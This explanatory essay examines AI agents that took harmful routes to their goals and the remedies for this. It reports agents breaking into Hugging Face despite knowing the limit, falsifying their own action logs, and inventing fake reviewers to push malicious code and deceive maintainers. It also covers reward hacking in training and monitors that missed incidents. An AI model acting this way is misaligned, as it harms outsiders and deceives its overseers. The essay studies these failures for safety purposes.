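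The third motive in the table resembles the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and collected access hoping it would prove useful. They showed much less of the predicted concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget gave in after other agents urged it to go ahead. It believed that its record already disqualified it, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

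### They knew it was out of bounds

The agents didn't attack Hugging Face because they misunderstood the task. In the sample of 10 to 30 records that the investigators checked for such a misunderstanding, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

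This is strong evidence for the fifth premise. The agents understood the limit well enough to state it, and went past it anyway.

Ethical objections had a small effect. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back. A third proposed to the other agents that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them did.

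Vaid's agents had copied cheats that the system appeared to approve. Here the encouragement came from the other agents, which also handed out assignments. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, so they may have treated these assignments as instructions.

The agents were also willing to deceive, mostly to fool the scorer. At least 7% of the agents in the records falsified the log of their own actions. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them was always about automatic scoring. There was little sign that agents planned to hide from people, although an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

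### What training had rewarded

About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site that showed a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine it was working on, gave itself full control of it and changed the time from there. It was rewarded because the post showed the right time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded.

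These rewards had the same defect as the points in the boat race, since they measured only the result, not how the agent got it. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. This fits the idea that training taught the model to look for a way round any obstacle, but doesn't prove it, because nobody has trained the same model without those rewards and compared the two. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the training because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

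### False reviewers

Two weeks after the break-in, agents in a different test lied to strangers. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

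In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words connected with the exercise. It found a real project and, as Willison shows from AISI's technical report, apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It then submitted a change containing malicious code. The people who maintain a project decide which changes to accept, so the agent tried to influence them. It invented several people, wrote to the maintainers under false names and used a second account to endorse its own work.

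When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It planned to have the second account post a few minutes later, so the support would look independent, and then thanked that account for its "independent verification". It also edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The accounts of the case mention pressure and lies but no threat, so it is deception rather than coercion. AISI found no resulting harm, though the agent briefly gained access to an isolated test environment in which a suspicious outsider had opened the code.

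AISI had made much of this possible by deliberately giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

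It is less clear what the agents' instructions allowed. AISI says it didn't specifically tell them to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet, because it wasn't obvious that models trained to behave well needed to be told. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model's two actions used the internet in ways the instructions prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the instructions limited some internet use but did not mention dealing with people.

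AISI also can't say when the agent realised that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. If the agent thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, it didn't believe it was deceiving real people when it invented reviewers. Its effort to make the second account look independent doesn't show that it knew the maintainers were real, because an agent that believed it was in a realistic simulation would do the same.

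### An attack on the wrong target

Another incident at OpenAI seems to have been a simple mix-up. *Inside AISIs AI Cyber Evaluation Incident* (Blake, 2026), a blog post for the software company Hexnode, describes a test with a fictional target that had the same name as a real website. A configuration error let the model reach the real site, which it attacked. A human contractor given the wrong address might have done the same. An accidental attack is dangerous and can harm a website's owner as much as a deliberate one, but this incident is weak evidence about whether a system will choose a harmful method that it knows is forbidden.

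The break-in at Hugging Face is at the other end of the scale, since the agents stated the limit and crossed it. The case of the false reviewers falls between the two. The agent seems to have picked its target by mistake, but it decided on its own to deceive the people in its way.

### Spreadsheets and proteins

These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear because all of the agents were doing hacking exercises. An agent told to attack a program is already trying to break in, so attacking the wrong computer is much closer to its assigned task than a crime would be for an agent asked to find a cheaper supplier. Lying to staff to get access is also a standard part of real hacking.

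Two smaller events in OpenAI's report help to answer this objection. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to break through the internal software store to the internet, and failed. On 13 May, another agent, which did have internet access, couldn't find a protein database file it needed, and used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to keep looking.

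Neither task involved security, the harm was slight, and OpenAI is the only source for both events. Still, they resemble the cheaper-supplier case more closely than the famous break-in does. In each, a harmless assignment proved impossible as set, and the agent turned to something it had no right to use.

### Rare accident or general tendency?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions used in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also accepts a good part of the blame. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a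 failure of alignment, meaning the models' own conduct, as much as of security.

None of these conditions is unusual on its own, though the combination may have been. Developers want persistent agents and increasingly have them work in teams. Impossible tasks are common because people often ask for things without knowing whether they can be done. For example, someone may ask for a cheaper supplier when they already have the cheapest one. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. AISI saw agents from another developer leave messages and accounts for later agents to use.

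A hundredfold reduction is large, but the remaining rate depends on the starting rate. If half of all runs led to an attack before the reduction, one in 200 still would.

The independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could test only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They weren't asked whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it made no undisclosed cuts that were important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted investigators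 to have the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but admit they might not have noticed. Any slant in its summaries probably made the agents look better than they were.

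Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This supports the view that the agent was not hostile. But the argument that agents could find harmful strategies does not depend on hostility, and a company whose private code has been copied has to deal with the consequences either way.

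AISI's staff, who test such models professionally, write that they hadn't anticipated agents using the internet against real people. Willison, a sceptic, thinks the result was "entirely unsurprising", because the agents had open internet access and no filters. He is right that this set-up made harm likely, but if attacks on strangers were predictable, that is hardly a reason to doubt that they can happen.

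Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports the other complaint, which is that the incidents may have been a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. AI companies do profit from that impression. But Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had identified itself as the source, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had violated its terms of service, so inventing the incidents would have required the victims' cooperation.

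The incidents give only a rough idea of how often agents behave like this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent at most. Agents that had found the message board and were still there when the attack began usually joined in. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

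AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and it had not noticed any in its own tests before an alarm went off on 28 July. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it has since scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for behaviour it might have missed.

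## What makes harmful strategies less likely

AISI's agents had open internet access and no explicit instruction against manipulating people, so one obvious remedy is to spell out more limits in the assignment. This addresses the second premise, that assignments omit part of what the user intends. Other remedies address other premises, and most of them make the system less useful.

### Spelling out what is forbidden

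In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models 23 hacking puzzles, which are solved by exploiting a flaw in a practice program to find hidden text. Solutions to such puzzles are often on the internet, and the models had a search tool. Each model tried every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to exploit the real flaw, and not to search for the solution or read the answer from the test's files. The third listed the forbidden actions in detail and warned that the test was monitored and that breaking the rules meant automatic failure.

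| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Successes that involved cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Short prohibition | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Detailed prohibition with a threat | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The prohibitions did not make the models less useful here. Honest solutions became more common, probably because models that would have looked up the answer had to try the puzzle instead.

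Some of the 33% hardly counts as cheating, because those models had a search tool and nobody had told them not to use it. For them, the prohibition was new information. But eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the strictest instructions. Runs with forbidden searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which a model looked for the answer in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Seven times under those instructions, a model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then broke it.

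Models also differed in how they responded. Claude Opus 4.8 went from trying to cheat on 65% of the puzzles to trying on none, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17%. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and warn that a difference of four puzzles or fewer could be chance.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found almost no benefit from instructions not to cheat. Its testers took a task on which o3 cheated especially often, making a script run faster, added a sentence or two to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rate was 70% when the prompt said that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts, but that is only two runs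 fewer than with the original prompt.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

- METR tested one model from 2025 on one task, and Kouremetis and colleagues found that models respond very differently to the same words.
- "Please do not cheat" leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating, while the more successful prohibitions named particular actions.
- o3 already seemed to know that its shortcuts were unwanted, so METR's sentences told it little that was new.
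- The strictest prohibition also said that a cheat would fail, which removes the reason to cheat. METR's sentences left the reward for cheating as it was.

No experiment has separated these explanations. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. An instruction more specific to the situation cut the cheating to three runs in ten, so wording can matter even for o3. If prohibitions work mainly through the threat of failure, they will be weakest on jobs where the model thinks nobody is checking.

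### Permission to stop

If an agent's task is impossible and it has no acceptable way to stop, all its options are bad. Permission to stop does not fully solve the problem, since 7% of Vaid's agents working alone cheated even though they were allowed to stop and explain what was wrong. But being unable to stop can contribute to harm. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

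An outside company had built all four exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the answer. A model that believes such a statement may conclude that a real website is part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network is misconfigured. It also advises them to check beforehand that the task can be solved.

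Anthropic tested the effect of clearer limits by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

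### Repairing the tests used in training

Training has already made some behaviour more likely by the time an AI receives instructions. Developers can also fix the tests used to reward behaviour during training, so that tricks no longer score higher than honest work.

METR recommends using a second model to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them, so that the cheating no longer works even when no one is checking for it. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Thaman cut cheating by 87.7% by hardening environments with repairs of this kind. METR warns that deducting points when the second model detects cheating also rewards cheating it can't detect, and cites work at OpenAI in which training against exploits sometimes led to cleverer ones.

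Doing this at the scale of a large AI company is hard. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken instructions. Some flawed tasks remained in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. As with Layzell's radios, people can't fix a flaw in the scoring until someone notices it.

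### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Even with an imperfect score, a system might be safe if it optimized that score less strongly. This addresses the third premise, that some high-scoring strategies are harmful, by making the system less likely to choose those strategies. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such a system in *Quantilizers* (2016).

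Suppose an agent looking for a cheaper supplier can generate a million plans of the sort an ordinary buyer might think of, and 100 of them are harmful. The agent scores each plan by its expected savings. A maximiser always chooses the plan with the highest score, even if that plan is to threaten someone.

Suppose 100 plans in a collection of one million are harmful. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best 1%, or 10,000 plans. If all 100 harmful plans are among them, which is the worst case, its chance of choosing one is 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%, up from 0.01% in the full collection. In general, a quantilizer that draws from the best fraction q makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, so an original chance of harm p becomes at most p/q. The expected damage also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. These limits hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

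However, the quantilizer rarely picks the best plan. If one plan in the million would halve the supplier's price, the quantilizer picks it only once in 10,000 tries. A smaller q gives better results on average but a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee has other limits:

- It depends on the original plans being mostly safe. If one in 100 is harmful, choosing from the best 1% could produce a harmful plan every time.
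- It applies to one choice. With a 1% risk each time, 100 independent choices carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of at least one harmful plan.
- The agent must choose whole plans. If it chooses from the best 10% afresh at each of three steps, a particular harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

A similar, practical method is to ask a language model for several answers and keep the one that scores best. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing a harmful answer, so the chance of choosing one is also at most 1%. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* applies a similar idea to training by penalising a policy for moving too far from one that people already trust. Both methods assume a safe starting point, but a language model whose training data included ransom notes and faulty tests may not be safe.

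### Charging for side effects

Designers can also weaken the third premise by subtracting from the system's score for every change it makes to the world. The system then has a reason to leave alone even things that nobody thought to mention.

The program that controlled the dam, whose score counted only the harvest, shows how this works. At the start, the farm and the village each got four units of water, and one unit was spare. Suppose the score also includes a penalty for each unit the program redirects to the farm, whether that unit was spare or came from the village. The first redirected unit adds 0.24 to the harvest, the second 0.21, the third 0.20, and the fifth and last 0.17.

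| Charge per unit | What the program does | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Takes the spare unit and all the village's water | 3.00 |
| 0.22 | Takes only the spare unit | 4.24 |
| 0.25 | Changes nothing | 4.00 |

With a penalty of 0.22 for changing its surroundings, the program leaves the village alone, although nobody told it that the village matters. A slightly higher penalty makes the program useless, and with a lower one it takes everything. An owner who doesn't know the right figure can start high and lower it until the program does something helpful. That would work here, but not if the helpful action required a bigger change than the harmful one, as vaccinating a country does compared with poisoning one well.

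Designers who penalize a program for changing the world also have to decide what counts as a change. If they compare the world with how it was at the start, the program has an incentive to stop other people from changing things too. If they compare it with what would have happened without the program, the program can have an incentive to undo its own work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after earning the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

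Alex Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing an action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. This penalizes gaining power as well as breaking things. A threatening email has almost no physical effect, but if it saves the system from shutdown, it greatly changes what the system can do later, so it would be penalized. The penalty might be very small for a lie that secures a small discount.

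### A sealed room

Cohen and colleagues' learner has no incentive to seize control of its reward because of how its sessions are set up. A person sits in a sealed room with a computer, asks the system for help and rewards its answers. The system aims only to maximize rewards in the current session, and opening the door ends the session. Once the system has learned that nothing it arranges outside the room can increase those rewards, it has no incentive to try.

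This design removes the gain from attacking outsiders, but it also removes most of what people want from an agent. A system in the room can't write to suppliers or look at their websites. It can suggest how the person might negotiate, but its reward is settled before the person leaves and tries the advice, so the reward can't depend on whether the advice works. The system therefore gains by sounding convincing, much as the robot hand gained by appearing to hold the object. It can also still affect the person in the room.

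Ordinary containment applies the same idea less securely. Developers isolate the agent's computer and use monitoring programs to stop the agent when it tries something dangerous. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the classifiers protecting its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents it has studied in depth. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

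### A system that isn't sure what people want

The remedies described so far limit how the system pursues its task but leave the task itself fixed. In an assistance game, the system instead treats the task as evidence of what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine are both rewarded according to the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know these at first and learns about them from what the person says and does.

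An agent that is uncertain about what its employer wants has a reason to accept correction. Suppose the agent has found a very cheap factory. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its employer would value the deal at +10, and a 20% chance that she would value it at −30 because the factory skips safety inspections. Signing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent shows her the deal first, she will approve it when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent has no reason to deceive her or disable her veto, because the veto only prevents losses.

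That reasoning weakens if the agent is nearly certain or she makes mistakes. Suppose the agent thinks the deal is 99% likely to be good and expects her to block one good deal in ten by mistake. Signing is then worth 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6 and asking is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, so the agent signs. She would sometimes want this, since an assistant that asks about everything isn't much help.

The agent is dangerous when it is certain and wrong. In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that a machine in this kind of game can stop deferring to a person if its designers gave it a faulty model of that person's preferences. Suppose the designers assumed that employers care only about price and delivery time. When this employer turns down a factory because of its safety record, the agent can only conclude that she wants faster delivery or has made a mistake. More observations will make it more confident about how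 she weighs price and speed, but none can teach it that she cares about safety. Eventually it may treat her veto as one of her mistakes. The second premise applies again because the agent's model of her now leaves out what the assignment used to leave out.

Designers can reduce this risk by allowing for a wider range of values and assigning some probability to reasons nobody has listed. A language model could help because its training text covers nearly everything people care about. But most of the support for assistance games comes from proofs and small simulations. In one of the larger attempts, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025 trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it what the finished house should look like. Applying the method to an agent with an email account would also require training the agent to care about its estimate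 of what people want, which is the difficulty the fifth premise describes.

### Teaching the reasons

Training can attack the fifth premise by giving a system other concerns strong enough to outweigh its task.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three staged tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

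In the next attempt, the examples again showed an AI behaving well, but this time it also explained itself. To produce them, the researchers gave a model extra instructions to think about things like honesty, rules and human decisions, then removed those instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the model's answers. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

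A set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger one produced the same improvement, though it looked nothing like the tests. In each conversation, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. In the last step of preparing the set, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step the rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered far more than the subject of the conversations.

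In a separate experiment from the same work, which counted only blackmail, the rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. That figure doesn't belong in this series.

These results weaken the fifth premise more than any others described so far, because the training changed what models did with an understanding they already had. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

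It is also uncertain how long the improvement lasts. In their experiments, it survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness. Another Anthropic study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, did not test whether its gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues found that same year that the effects of similar early training often disappear after more training.

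### When cheating spreads

Training can also lead to bad conduct that nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and were rewarded for it. The models also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share their developers' aims.

One explanation is that a model which repeatedly does something it regards as wrong becomes more likely to act like a character who does wrong in general. This would fit the finding that Claude behaved differently when it had another name. If the explanation is right, telling a model that cheating is allowed might prevent wider misconduct, just as we don't expect people who bluff at poker to start lying to their friends. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this method, called inoculation prompting, by changing the training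 instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct did not follow.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download and retrain. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests and told the model about the available tricks. By the end of training, it cheated nearly every time. In one of their checks for wider misconduct, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand its role if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules. It could fabricate a violation. Models that had learned to cheat without special instructions did worse on the combined checks than models that hadn't learned to cheat. With the changed instruction, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

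The researchers also tried to do without the changed instruction. Before teaching the model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale where higher is worse.

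Documents and stories did work for Kutasov and colleagues. Jose and Stastny suggest the results differ because such documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In support of this, they found that documents linking cheating to particular ethical opinions, previously unconnected with it, led cheating models to adopt those opinions.

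The changed instruction is not fully reliable either. Another replication, by Satvik Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Even where the instruction works, the model still cheats, so a company that wants working software still has a model that fakes it.

### Eighty faulty tasks

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could show that its training had rewarded similar conduct, but not that the rewards had caused the attack. In August 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment that came closer to testing whether such rewards cause harmful behavior. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew to be hackable. They then placed it in simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another language model simulating the computers and networks.

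The retrained model escaped its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outsiders' systems. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring, and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe in the hacking simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

This is the best evidence so far that faulty rewards can produce attacks on outsiders, though it comes from simulations. It doesn't show how much faulty rewards contributed to any real incident, because the researchers deliberately collected known bad tasks and trained on them. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to its own incidents, but says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misconduct.

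The spread was also narrower than in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought rewards beyond the current episode. It seems to have pursued little beyond a high score on the current task. It still attacked outsiders, because breaking into their systems could help with that task. A system that pursues reward only within the current episode is therefore safe only if it is sealed off from the outside world, as Cohen and colleagues' design requires.

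### How far a perfect score carries

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. That doesn't show it would never misbehave, even in the same scenarios. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The bigger problem is that a model can do well on a known test and still misbehave in the other situations where people use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had nearly the same score on the blackmail test, both close to zero. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios structured like the test, and in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The score was more informative for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had not trained it on those scenarios.

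A model's score can also fall because it recognises the test, as apparently happened with Sonnet 4.5 in the original blackmail scenario. A model can improve on one kind of misconduct but still show another. Anthropic has used the methods from Kutasov and colleagues' work on all its released models since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.8 gave false labels to protect other models' refusals in Lynch and colleagues' experiment.

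In a more serious example, one of the four incidents with an open internet connection, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's audit of the model before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the targets were real and no solution within the rules.

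When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result may therefore overstate or understate what they would do to real people. Anthropic has added an exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests, but future models will have to be judged on situations that those tests do not yet include.
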